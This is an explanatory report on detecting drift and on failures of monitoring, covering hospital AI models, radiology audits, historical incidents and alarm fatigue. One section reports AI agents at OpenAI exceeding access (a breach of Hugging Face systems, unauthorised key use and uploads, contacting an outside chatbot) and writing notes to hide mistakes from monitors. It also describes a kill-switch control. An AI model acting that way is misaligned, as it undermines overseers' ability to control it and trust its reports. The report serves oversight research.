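A fall in accuracy can mean that the model has aged or that this year's cases are harder. Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, separated the two by training a new model for every year. Their models predict whether a psychiatric patient will attempt suicide within a year, using records from Mass General Brigham. For each year from 2010 to 2020, they compared the new model with older ones on the same year's patients:

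ageing after Δ years = average of (AUC of new model − AUC of model trained Δ years earlier) / (AUC of new model − 0.5)

Subtracting 0.5 in the denominator expresses the loss as a share of the new model's advantage over guessing. If the new model has an AUC of 0.80 and an eight-year-old one has 0.74, the loss is 0.06/0.30, or 20%.

Xiong and colleagues tested several ways to train a model. The simplest uses only the latest year's data, and a model trained that way lost more than 17% after eight years. Pooling uses data from all the years so far. TransGLM borrows from past years that resemble the latest one. Maximin combines the yearly models to do as well as possible in the worst year. Their own method, ADAPT, also prepares for the worst case, but considers only mixtures of past and present models that still work on current patients.

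| Training method | Average AUC when new | Loss after 2 years | Loss after 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 0.815 | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Pooling | 0.800 | 5.1% | 12.1% |
| TransGLM | 0.794 | 6.5% | 18.0% |
| Maximin | 0.730 | 3.5% | 5.2% |

Maximin's performance declined least over eight years, but mainly because it was poor to begin with. An eight-year-old ADAPT model would still rank patients better than a new Maximin model. An operator who chose a system for its stability alone could therefore choose one that was never very accurate.

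Comparing an old model with a new one also reveals a loss that an ordinary monitor would miss. ADAPT models trained in earlier years had AUCs of 0.862 to 0.909 when tested on patients from 2020. New ADAPT models averaged 0.815 in their own years, so the 2020 patients were apparently easier to rank. A hospital that compared an old model's 2020 score with its score at launch might have concluded that the model was improving.

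Training data seemed to become less useful after a change in record-keeping. American hospitals switched to a new system of diagnosis codes in October 2015. A pooled model trained on data up to 2019 had an AUC of 0.888 on 2020 patients, compared with 0.824 for one trained on data only up to 2015. The longer gap between the older training data and the 2020 patients may also explain some of this difference.

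At a second health system, Duke University, two-year-old models from Boston also lost accuracy, by 2.6% if trained with ADAPT and by 11.5% if trained on a single year of data.

The eight-year figures are less certain than the two-year ones, because only three pairs of years between 2010 and 2020 are eight years apart. The study is also another test on stored data rather than a record of models in use. It measures only ranking, so if calibration tends to fail sooner than ranking, as it did in three of Kopanitsa's four systems, these figures understate how quickly the stated risks would have become unreliable.

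### Auditing X-rays that no radiologist reads

All these methods need a source of correct answers. For most X-ray software, that source is a radiologist who reads the same image, so a hospital can audit the cases where the two disagree. Some companies now offer software that reports normal chest X-rays on its own. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) points out that this audit is then impossible, because there is no second reading to compare with the software's.

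Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists read a random selection of the images that the software has called normal. Random selection matters because doctors who choose for themselves will mostly pick images that already look suspicious. Nash and colleagues expect too few reports of harm for hospitals to rely on, since staff seldom report incidents with medical devices. A missed tumour may also come to light only months later, when nobody connects it with the old X-ray.

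Most hospitals have yet to face this problem. Nash and colleagues explain that British rules require a human to sign off every report, which prevents autonomous reporting there. Oxipit, which makes such software, reports on its page *Transforming radiology workflows* that Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands had not adopted fully autonomous reporting either, because a physician must validate the results.

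One trial gives an idea of how large the audit would have to be. In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran an AI model in the background at five British hospital sites for a year while radiologists reported every image as usual. The model called 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays normal. Experts reviewed the disagreements and found 31 clinically significant misses.

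Storey and colleagues give the miss rate as 0.05% of all X-rays. In autonomous reporting, however, the software would issue final reports only on the images it called normal, and 31 of those 12,422 images were misses, a rate of 0.25%, or about one in 400. If radiologists re-read 100 of these images at random, they would most likely find no misses. They would need to re-read about 1,200 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

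The delay formula for statistical alarms can be used to estimate how long drift would take to detect. Suppose the five sites audit a tenth of the images called normal, about 24 a week, and accept a false-alarm level of 1%.

| Change in the miss rate | Audited images needed | Time at 24 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% to 0.5% | About 4,750 | Nearly four years |
| 0.25% to 2.5% | About 130 | Five to six weeks |

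A random audit of this size is reasonable protection against a serious failure, such as a new scanner whose images the software cannot interpret, but it is a poor way to find a modest decline. By the time the audit detected a doubled miss rate, the software would have missed about 120 more significant findings than expected. Auditing every image would shorten the wait to about 20 weeks but save no work.

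Hospitals can make better use of the same reading time by sampling more heavily where errors are likely, such as among images the software only just classed as normal, and correcting the estimate for the uneven sampling. Nash and colleagues suggest giving radiologists a random share of normal images to preserve their sense of what normal looks like, and these readings could also serve as the audit.

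Auditors should not see the software's verdict, because it may influence them. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, asked readers at two British hospital trusts to accept or reject the AI's findings on stored X-rays over three months. At one trust, the modelled rate of agreement rose from about 70% to more than 80% over ten sessions, but at the other it did not rise. Only four readers took part at each site, and no individual's change was large enough to trigger an alarm. The study had no independent record of the correct findings, so the readers at the first trust may have learned when to trust the AI, or they may have stopped checking carefully.

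### Causes, unmeasured systems and AI agents

In Kopanitsa's records, missing inputs and poor calibration occurred together, but the records don't establish that one caused the other. A crowded winter could have led to both if staff entered data late and sicker patients arrived. To investigate, a hospital could take stored cases with complete inputs, delete the inputs that now tend to arrive late, and rerun the unchanged model. If this reproduced most of the loss of calibration, missing data would be a plausible cause.

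The four systems are also not a random sample. Kopanitsa excluded any system that the organisation had retrained or given new thresholds, since deliberate changes would have obscured the drift. The excluded systems may have drifted the most, if somebody had noticed the drift and intervened. The study also required good validation records and detailed logs, which poorly managed systems often lack. Although all four systems declined, we therefore cannot infer what share of hospital AI systems decline.

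Many systems leave no record to study. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention*, a 2026 review, notes that many institutions deploy AI without a sustainable way to monitor it. Monitoring data can also be lost. In the study by Luis and colleagues, the platform kept raw monitoring data for 30 days, and the researchers extracted the data from one of the two sites too late to check whether the inputs or the AI's outputs had drifted there.

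Hospital models' rates of decline are a poor guide to how quickly AI agents will decline. Kopanitsa's models stayed the same, answered one kind of question and usually got an outcome label eventually. An agent accumulates memory, its operator may replace the underlying model, and much of its work never gets a label. Older evidence on language models is hard to interpret. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's GPT-4 retook a radiology exam after several months and changed 25.5% of its answers. But GPT-4 might have changed many of those answers even if it had retaken the exam within an hour, so the figure alone doesn't show how much of the change was drift rather than random variation.

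The simplest checks probably carry over best to agents. An agent also has missing and late inputs, such as a search that returns nothing, a database that does not respond or a price list from last year. Its operator can count these for each tool, much as Mayo Clinic counts runs for each algorithm. The hospital records give some reason to expect that an agent would make worse decisions when these counts rise, but none of those records come from agents.

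A random audit can work for agents too, because a human reader can judge a decision that has no outcome label. But each case may take much longer to review. A radiologist can read a chest X-ray in minutes, while checking why an agent refused a refund may mean reading weeks of correspondence. At an hour per case, one person would need more than three working weeks to review the 130 cases needed to detect a tenfold rise in errors from 0.25%, and more than two years to review the 4,750 needed to detect a doubling.

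## Accidents and incidents in which monitoring failed

When an undetected fault kills people or costs a company millions, investigators often reconstruct it hour by hour, including who received which warning. Routine monitoring records are seldom that detailed. In the cases below, there was usually some sign of the fault well before anyone acted on it.

### Dhahran, 1991: an error that grew with running time

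On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A nearby Patriot air defence battery did not fire. It had been running for more than 100 hours, and by then its radar was searching in the wrong place.

*Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office, explains the fault. After the radar detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts the small area of sky, called the range gate, where the missile should appear next. In the expected state, the missile is at the centre of the gate.

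The prediction depends on the time, which the Patriot's clock counted in tenths of a second. To convert the count to seconds, the software multiplied it by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, just as 1/3 does in decimal, and the computer kept only 24 bits. The stored value was too small by about 0.000000095, according to University of Toronto's *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors*. In 100 hours the clock counts 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3.6 million tenths, so the error grows to

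3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The shifts in GAO's table imply a missile speed of 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere, the report gives the speed as 3,750 miles per hour, which would make the last shift in the table about 575 metres.

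The rounding error alone should have been harmless because, as Skeel points out in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses. If both times are too small by the same 0.0001%, a one-second gap is wrong by only a millionth of a second. But when the Army modified the software to deal with fast missiles, it introduced a more accurate time conversion. The program needed this conversion in about half a dozen places, and the programmers did not insert it in all of them. The computer then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, so the errors no longer cancelled and the result drifted steadily until it was off by the full 0.34 seconds.

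The Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and US commanders decided against external ones because they feared a recorder might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use them, and their data gave the Army two weeks' warning. On 11 February, the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. According to the office, the system cannot track a Scud once the shift reaches 50%. Since the shift is proportional to running time, it would reach that level after 8 × 50/20 = 20 hours. GAO found that Army officials did not use the data to work this out because they assumed nobody ran a battery for so long.

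The office released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February it warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not say how long. The battery at Dhahran began its last run at about that time. Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991) show that the new software reached Saudi Arabia on 24 February, but nobody installed it in the Dhahran battery until after the attack. GAO reports that it reached Dhahran itself on 26 February.

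Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. Restarting every ten hours would have kept the shift at or below 25% and taken only a few minutes a day. The crew needed only a limit on the hours since the last restart, not a statistical alarm. But operators often see a long run without a restart as a good sign, and the Patriot's designers had expected it to stay in one place for only a few hours.

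The battery ran for about 80 hours past the 20-hour limit. The soldiers might have died even if the clock had been correct, because, as Skeel notes, there were serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

### Ohio, 2003: alarms that stopped without an alarm

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people. It began in Ohio, where the control-room alarms at the utility FirstEnergy had failed almost two hours earlier.

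FirstEnergy's alarms alerted operators when a power line disconnected or a voltage left its permitted range, so operators took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was normal. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the alarm software stalled while processing a single event shortly after 14:14, and new data built up until it overflowed the software's input buffers. FirstEnergy had not set up an alarm for a failure of the alarm software.

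| Time | Event | Who learned of it at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | Last valid alarm | Nobody |
| 14:20 | Remote terminals begin to fail | IT staff, by automatic page |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring utility phones about a line that briefly disconnected | Control room |
| 14:41 | Main alarm server fails | IT staff, by automatic page |
| 14:54 | Backup server fails | IT staff, by automatic page |
| 15:05 | First of three major lines fails | No alarm at FirstEnergy |
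| 15:08 | IT staff restart the main server | IT staff |
| 15:32 | Second line fails | No alarm at FirstEnergy |
| 15:41 | Third line fails | No alarm at FirstEnergy |
| 15:42 | Control room tells IT staff that the alarms are not working | Both |
| Soon after 16:00 | Blackout | Everyone |

The IT staff did not tell the operators about the server failures. After the restart at 15:08, their diagnostics showed that every expected process was running, so they believed they had solved the problem. The alarm software was still frozen, and they did not check with the control room. A timed heartbeat might have given the same false reassurance, but a test alarm sent to the operators' screens every few minutes would have stopped appearing soon after 14:14.

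The operators had other clues. Screens that normally refreshed within three seconds took up to 59 seconds. Paper charts in the control room kept scrolling after the servers failed, but the pens drew flat lines because they were repeating the last valid measurement. Power demand is never perfectly constant, so a flat line is a departure from the expected state. The task force found no sign that any operator noticed the flat lines.

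People outside FirstEnergy had better information. The neighbouring utility, American Electric Power, called about the line that had disconnected at 14:27, but FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report. The regional coordinator, Midwest ISO, received signals that FirstEnergy lines had disconnected, but its staff missed them and would have had to look up which line each signal referred to. FirstEnergy's operators also trusted their outdated screens over what callers told them, so for a while the failed monitor did more harm than having no monitor would have done.

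Software was only part of the cause of the blackout. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by NERC, the industry's reliability council, attributes it to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations. All three lines failed because they touched trees that FirstEnergy had let grow too tall, and the first was carrying only 44% of its rated load. Working alarms could not have prevented that first contact, but they would have alerted the operators to the line's failure roughly an hour before the blackout.

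### Knight Capital, 2012: 97 emails before the market opened

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to stock exchanges. The router was supposed to stop once an order was complete. On 1 August 2012 it failed to stop, and in about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight lost more than $460 million.

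According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight stopped using a trading function called Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the part of the code that counted completed shares and did not retest Power Peg. In late July 2012, a technician installed new software on only seven of the router's eight servers. The new software reused a switch that had once turned on Power Peg, so orders that reached the eighth server on 1 August started the old function, which no longer stopped when an order had been filled.

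At 8:01 that morning, 89 minutes before the market opened, another Knight system began sending a group of staff emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before trading began. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The SEC concludes that a procedure for including them in Knight's monitoring could have prevented the losses.

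That conclusion is plausible but benefits from hindsight. How clear the warning was depends on how many such emails arrived on an ordinary morning. If there were usually none, a simple count would have raised an alarm within minutes, but if there were several hundred, somebody would have had to know that this particular error mattered.

Comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it would have been a more reliable check, and the SEC criticises Knight for not having one. Another part of Knight's software had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the router never received this information. A rule that the router may not buy or sell more shares than the customer ordered needs no reference period and would not have gone out of date between 2003 and 2012.

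Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account that received the unwanted trades. The limit could have stopped the trading, but Knight had not connected it to the router. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold another $3.15 billion it did not own. If these positions had all built up in that account at a steady rate, they would have passed the limit within the first second. Knight's monitoring screen did not show the limits, sent no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened, but they could not quickly tell where it came from because the account held trades from several sources.

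Staff first tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which made matters worse because incoming orders could then start Power Peg there too. Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. It was losing $10 million a minute, so disconnecting first and looking for the cause afterwards would almost certainly have been cheaper.

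### Anthropic, 2025: worse answers from an unchanged model

A fault in an AI service can be harder to notice, because a slightly worse answer looks much like a normal one. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025. The faults were in the infrastructure that runs the models, not in the models themselves.

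- From 5 August, some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of its requests at first. After a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers, the share reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August.
- From 25 August to 2 September, a configuration error occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious mistakes into computer code.
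- In late August, new code for choosing the next word exposed a hidden fault that sometimes made the software discard the most probable word. Anthropic withdrew the change from one model on 4 September and from another on 12 September.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, Anthropic announced in a public notice, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes.

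Anthropic normally tests changes on benchmarks, has engineers try them and releases them to a small group first. The postmortem gives several reasons why these checks did not work. The test results were noisy, and Claude often recovered from an isolated mistake. Symptoms differed between platforms. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to users' conversations, which made the bad answers hard to examine.

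The small share of affected requests also made the fault hard to detect. Suppose Claude normally fails 20% of a set of test tasks, and every misrouted request also fails. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the failure rate rises from 20% to about 20.6%. By the delay formula for statistical alarms, detecting that rise at a false-alarm level of 1% would take about 36,000 tasks. With 16% misrouted, the failure rate is about 33%, and around 100 tasks would be enough. Many misrouted requests probably still got a good answer, so detection would take more tasks than these estimates. Tests on a separate, correctly configured server would never detect the fault.

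The average also did not reflect how unevenly the fault affected users. If one of a user's requests went to the wrong server, the next was likely to go there too, while most other users noticed nothing. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

Much narrower checks would have needed far less data. For example, software could count the short requests sent to servers meant for long ones, a number that should be close to zero. This count doesn't measure the quality of the answers, so operators still need broad tests and user reports to find faults that nobody has anticipated. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process, developed more sensitive evaluations, and said it would run these evaluations continuously on live systems.

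A better record of changes might also have shortened the search. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the change that sent more requests to the wrong servers, but staff did not immediately connect the two because the change seemed routine. Anthropic says it had no clear way to link complaints to its recent changes. A graph of daily complaints, marked with the date of every change, would have been an easy first step.

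### OpenAI, 2026: from detection to response

In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests gained access to systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons for strengthening OpenAI's monitoring: this incident and early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities.

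OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and extended its monitoring to more of the work in which models use tools. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every word fragment it produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert concerned a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could show within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

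On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six earlier incidents and introduced a new internal process for reporting such cases (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Some of the incidents had gone unnoticed for days or weeks. An internal model used an access key without authorisation on 15 May, and OpenAI found out ten days later, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*. Another model wrote unrelated instructions into its own working summaries on 18 July, and the company discovered this on 9 August.

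An unauthorised file upload apparently took much longer to find, about seven months. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates it to October 2025, and Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists what seems to be the same case as discovered on 25 May 2026. OpenAI discovered at least three of the cases that day, which suggests that somebody found them by searching past activity rather than from an alarm. Such a search can still be valuable because it finds faults that no monitor was set up to detect at the time.

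Some agents have written notes in their summaries telling their later selves to hide mistakes. Mediafax reports that OpenAI found this behaviour in 2.15% of the monitored summaries from the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra. The newer model's lower rate is encouraging, but it could mean either that agents conceal less or that their concealment is harder to see. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. An operator that already checks summaries for missing rules should also check them for added instructions.

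Later in the year, the response failed even though the monitor worked well. In September, an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot that it was not supposed to reach. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. The run should have stopped automatically but did not. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying that this led to confusion about whether anyone should stop it. Staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours later.

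The alert came sooner than the August target required. But if the 30-minute review limit applied here, staff stopped the run about two hours too late. Detection took only about a tenth of the total time, so an instant alert would have made little difference.

OpenAI then paused some training and testing of its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI also disclosed similar incidents only months after they happened, according to The Indian Express.

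### A halt system that does not rely on the job

In November 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works:

1. Each job gets an identification number from Control Room when it starts.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the software that runs the model.
3. That software checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
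4. If a person or a monitor has ordered the job to stop, the software refuses the request.

The control cuts off the job's supply of model output, so it works even if the job's own code ignores a command to stop and keeps running. OpenAI put the control on the few central routes through which all jobs get model output because researchers constantly write and change the code of individual jobs.

The halt takes up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions briefly to handle the volume of requests, an arrangement that resembles a very short lease. If Control Room itself fails, the software refuses all requests, so the failure would be obvious almost at once. By contrast, when FirstEnergy's alarm system failed, it looked the same as when there was nothing to report. Control Room's protection covers only its own failure, so a job could still continue if a monitor silently stopped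 flagging anything.

As CIOL emphasises, the 35 seconds begin when Control Room receives the order to stop, not when the agent does something wrong. In the September run, the alert took 15 minutes and the decision took two and a half hours. Letting a monitor send the order automatically can shorten the decision time, but then every false alarm may stop a job. OpenAI has not published how often it has used the system or how many of the stops were mistaken, so how much disruption automatic halts cause is unknown.

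### The cases compared

| Case | Expected state | Signal that existed | Who could see it | How long the departure lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dhahran, 1991 | Missile at the centre of the range gate | 20% shift after eight hours | Israeli commanders, Patriot Project Office | About 80 hours beyond the limit |
| Ohio, 2003 | An alarm for every important change in the grid | Automatic pages, flat charts, phone calls | IT staff, operators, neighbouring utility | About 90 minutes until operators reported it |
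| Knight Capital, 2012 | No more shares traded than ordered | 97 emails, a position far above its limit | Staff on the email list, senior staff | 45 minutes of trading, after 89 minutes of emails |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Equal answer quality on all servers | User complaints | Users, Anthropic staff | About a month until the first fix for the routing fault |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | No contact with outside services | Alert after 15 minutes | Human reviewer | About 2 hours 45 minutes |

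In the first four cases, the warning reached someone who did not know what it meant or had no instructions to act on it. A more sensitive detector would probably have helped Anthropic, but it would not have helped Knight or FirstEnergy much, since their staff already had more signals than they used.

These cases cannot show how often monitoring fails, because investigators write reports about disasters. Another Patriot battery might have run for 100 hours that week with the same error, but if no Scud had flown toward it, nobody would have had a reason to investigate. Drift that a monitor catches early seldom leads to a public report either. If monitors caught 95 of 100 dangerous faults, someone reading accident reports might see only the other five and conclude that monitors never work.

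The sources also differ in independence. GAO checked the Army's explanation by examining the Patriot's software and repeating the key calculations. Knight agreed to pay $12 million (SEC 2013) but neither admitted nor denied most of the findings. Anthropic and OpenAI investigated themselves and chose what to publish. OpenAI warns that its six disclosures do not measure how often its models behave this way.

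To estimate how well its monitors work, an operator would have to record how every real fault was found, including those that an alarm caught before they did any harm. Suppose alarms catch 30 faults in a year, and complaints and audits reveal ten that the alarms missed. The alarms caught at most 75% of the faults, since there may be others that nobody has found.

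## Who watches, and how people respond to alarms

In most of the accidents above, a warning reached somebody who did not act on it. One possible reason, which psychologists have studied since the Second World War, is that people watching for rare signals tend to miss more of them as time goes on.

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British aircrews on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for German submarines, and missed more of them the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. His laboratory test, first published in 1948, imitated the radar with a pointer that moved around a blank dial. According to Shalev in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, the pointer moved one step every second, but 12 times in 20 minutes it jumped two steps. Participants had to report these double steps, which made up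 one in 100 movements.

*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Research Council, reports that watchers' accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and then more slowly for the rest of a two-hour session. A half-hour break restored it completely.

Mackworth also tried to keep people alert. After an hour, a caller telephoned some participants and encouraged them to try harder, and their detections rose sharply. Telling others to expect more signals after an hour, when an aircraft on a second display would enter a danger zone, made no difference. The call may have helped mainly because it interrupted a monotonous task. In a later experiment described in *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. Mackworth also found that telling people how well they were doing helped.

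The size of the decline is less certain than its existence. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies and found that for stationary signals, such as a flash of light, the loss was small and stopped growing within about 35 minutes. Moving signals like Mackworth's pointer produced larger losses, which Teichner put down to tired eyes. He thought none of the studies was really adequate, because most gave participants little practice and few measured how well people could detect the signal before the watch began.

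We also can't learn much about a control room full of screens from experiments with a simple clock. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments in which people monitored between six and 36 sources for several hours. They missed many signals throughout, but their performance declined little or not at all. In another experiment, with three displays, performance began to decline from the first signal.

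### Blindness, caution or absence

Researchers still disagree about what gets worse during a watch. The watcher may become less able to tell a signal from an ordinary event, want more evidence before reporting a signal, or stop looking for a while.

A watcher's growing caution is difficult to distinguish from a loss of ability because watchers seldom report a signal that isn't there. Suppose someone wrongly reports one in 1,000 ordinary events at the start of a watch and, having become more cautious, one in 3,000 later. If each period contains 500 ordinary events, there will usually be no false reports in either. The record then shows only that the person reported fewer real signals, which looks like a loss of ability.

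Recent studies mostly favour caution and lapses as explanations. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) cites one study that found all three effects, and later studies with the same method that found only caution and lapses. *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* (Skinner, Cook and colleagues, 2026) also attributes the decline to caution. Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single explanation will cover every case.

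If caution is the main cause, a clearer display won't help much, because the watcher has learned that signals hardly ever come. Klein and Feltmate describe a test in which people looked for an oversized disc in a row of six. The share of rows containing one ranged from 2% to 36%. When the discs were common, people found a larger share of them but also reported more that weren't there. Drift that occurs once in several years is at the rare end of this scale.

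### Why most alarms about rare faults are false

An automatic alarm means that nobody has to stare at a display, but somebody still has to believe it. Suppose drift begins on one day in 1,000. A daily test catches 99% of cases and raises a false alarm on 1% of normal days. In 100,000 days, there are 100 days on which drift begins and 99,900 normal ones:

- real alarms: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- false alarms: 99,900 × 0.01 = 999
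- share of alarms that are real: 99 / (99 + 999) = 9%

One system would raise about four alarms a year, with nearly three years between real ones. Someone who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right about 10 times out of 11, but would miss every case of drift.

A more sensitive test hardly changes this, because almost all the alarms come from the normal days. Reducing false alarms helps far more:

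| Rule | Drift caught | Alarms per year | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 99% | 4.0 | 9% |
| Test that catches every case | 100% | 4.0 | 9% |
| False alarms on 0.1% of normal days | 99% | 0.7 | 50% |
| Alarm only after two positive days in a row | 98% | 0.4 | 91% |

The last rule works because drift lasts longer than most chance fluctuations. It adds one day of delay. But the 91% figure holds only if errors are independent, and a public holiday can distort the data for several days in a row.

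### 2.5 million alarms in a month

Hospitals have the best records of what happens when alarms are frequent and mostly false. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the patient monitors in five intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The monitors raised 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 were audible, an average of 187 per bed per day.

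Four nurse researchers reviewed 12,671 alarms for six kinds of dangerous heart rhythm. They compared each alarm with all the available heart traces and, where possible, with blood pressure and oxygen readings. For example, they counted an alarm as false if it signaled that the heart had stopped while the blood pressure still rose and fell with each beat. By these standards, 88.8% of the alarms were false.

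This figure covers only about 0.5% of the alarms, so it doesn't give the false-alarm rate for the rest. Because the reviewers started from alarms, they also could not count dangerous events that the monitors missed.

Even a correct alarm may need no action. The reviewers confirmed 168 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can be fatal, but 93% of these episodes were too short to need treatment, leaving about 12 that were long enough to need it.

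Some of the noise came from the hospital's decision to change several of the manufacturer's silent messages into audible alarms. One of these was for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that persisted in some patients and kept setting off the alarm. Other alarms occurred because the software failed to count weak heartbeats on some traces, although they were visible on others.

Other hospitals report similar loads. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites an average of 350 alerts per bed per day at Johns Hopkins Hospital, and 771 in one of its units. It also cites an older study in which staff recorded 2,176 alarms in a week and judged that 5.5% led to a change in treatment. These counts are based on different definitions of an alarm, so we can't use them to tell which hospital was noisier.

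Staff can stop responding to alarms that sound frequently, which is known as alarm fatigue. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites evidence that nurses ignore alarms or switch them off when they shouldn't. Drew and colleagues describe a patient's death at a prestigious American medical centre, which the press reported in 2010. The monitor had raised several low heart rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

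Computer security teams have the same problem. Srikumar and Nguyen write that analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% suffer burnout, though they don't name the survey behind that figure. Much of the data on alert overload comes from companies that sell software to reduce it and so benefit if the problem looks severe.

### How many alarms one person can answer

Chemical plants and refineries try to limit in advance how many alarms operators receive. EEMUA 191, a British industry guide, recommends that an operator get no more than about one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation. The American standard ISA-18.2 sets a similar target of about six an hour and treats 12 an hour as the most a person can manage. It defines more than ten alarms in ten minutes as a flood. These numbers come mainly from industrial experience. A plant can meet the average target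 and still overwhelm its staff during an emergency.

An intensive care nurse with two patients would get 374 audible alarms a day at the San Francisco rate, or about 16 an hour. That is above the industrial maximum, and the nurse also has to look after the patients.

ISA-18.2 also restricts alarms to conditions that need a timely response from the operator. A message that needs no response belongs in a log. Knight Capital's 97 emails, by contrast, needed a response but went out as routine messages.

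For AI agents, even six alerts an hour would usually be too many. A plant operator may need only a minute to open a valve, but a reviewer may need half an hour to work out why an agent approved a refund. At that rate, one person could review at most 16 alerts in an eight-hour day. If the agent makes 10,000 decisions a day, a monitor with one reviewer can flag no more than 0.16% of them. The agent monitor that Dhodapkar and Pishori tested raised false alarms on 11.8% of safe runs. The agent's operator can set the alarm threshold to fit the available staff, or hire more staff if the monitor would then miss too much.

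Hospitals have greatly reduced the number of alarms. Boston Medical Center cut audible alarms on a cardiac ward from about 88,000 a week to about 10,000, mostly by changing default settings so that an alarm sounded only if a nurse had to act. It reported no harm from missed events, but the trial lasted six weeks, which is too short to rule out rare harms. *Reducing medical device alarms by an order of magnitude* reports a tenfold drop in alarms in intensive care.

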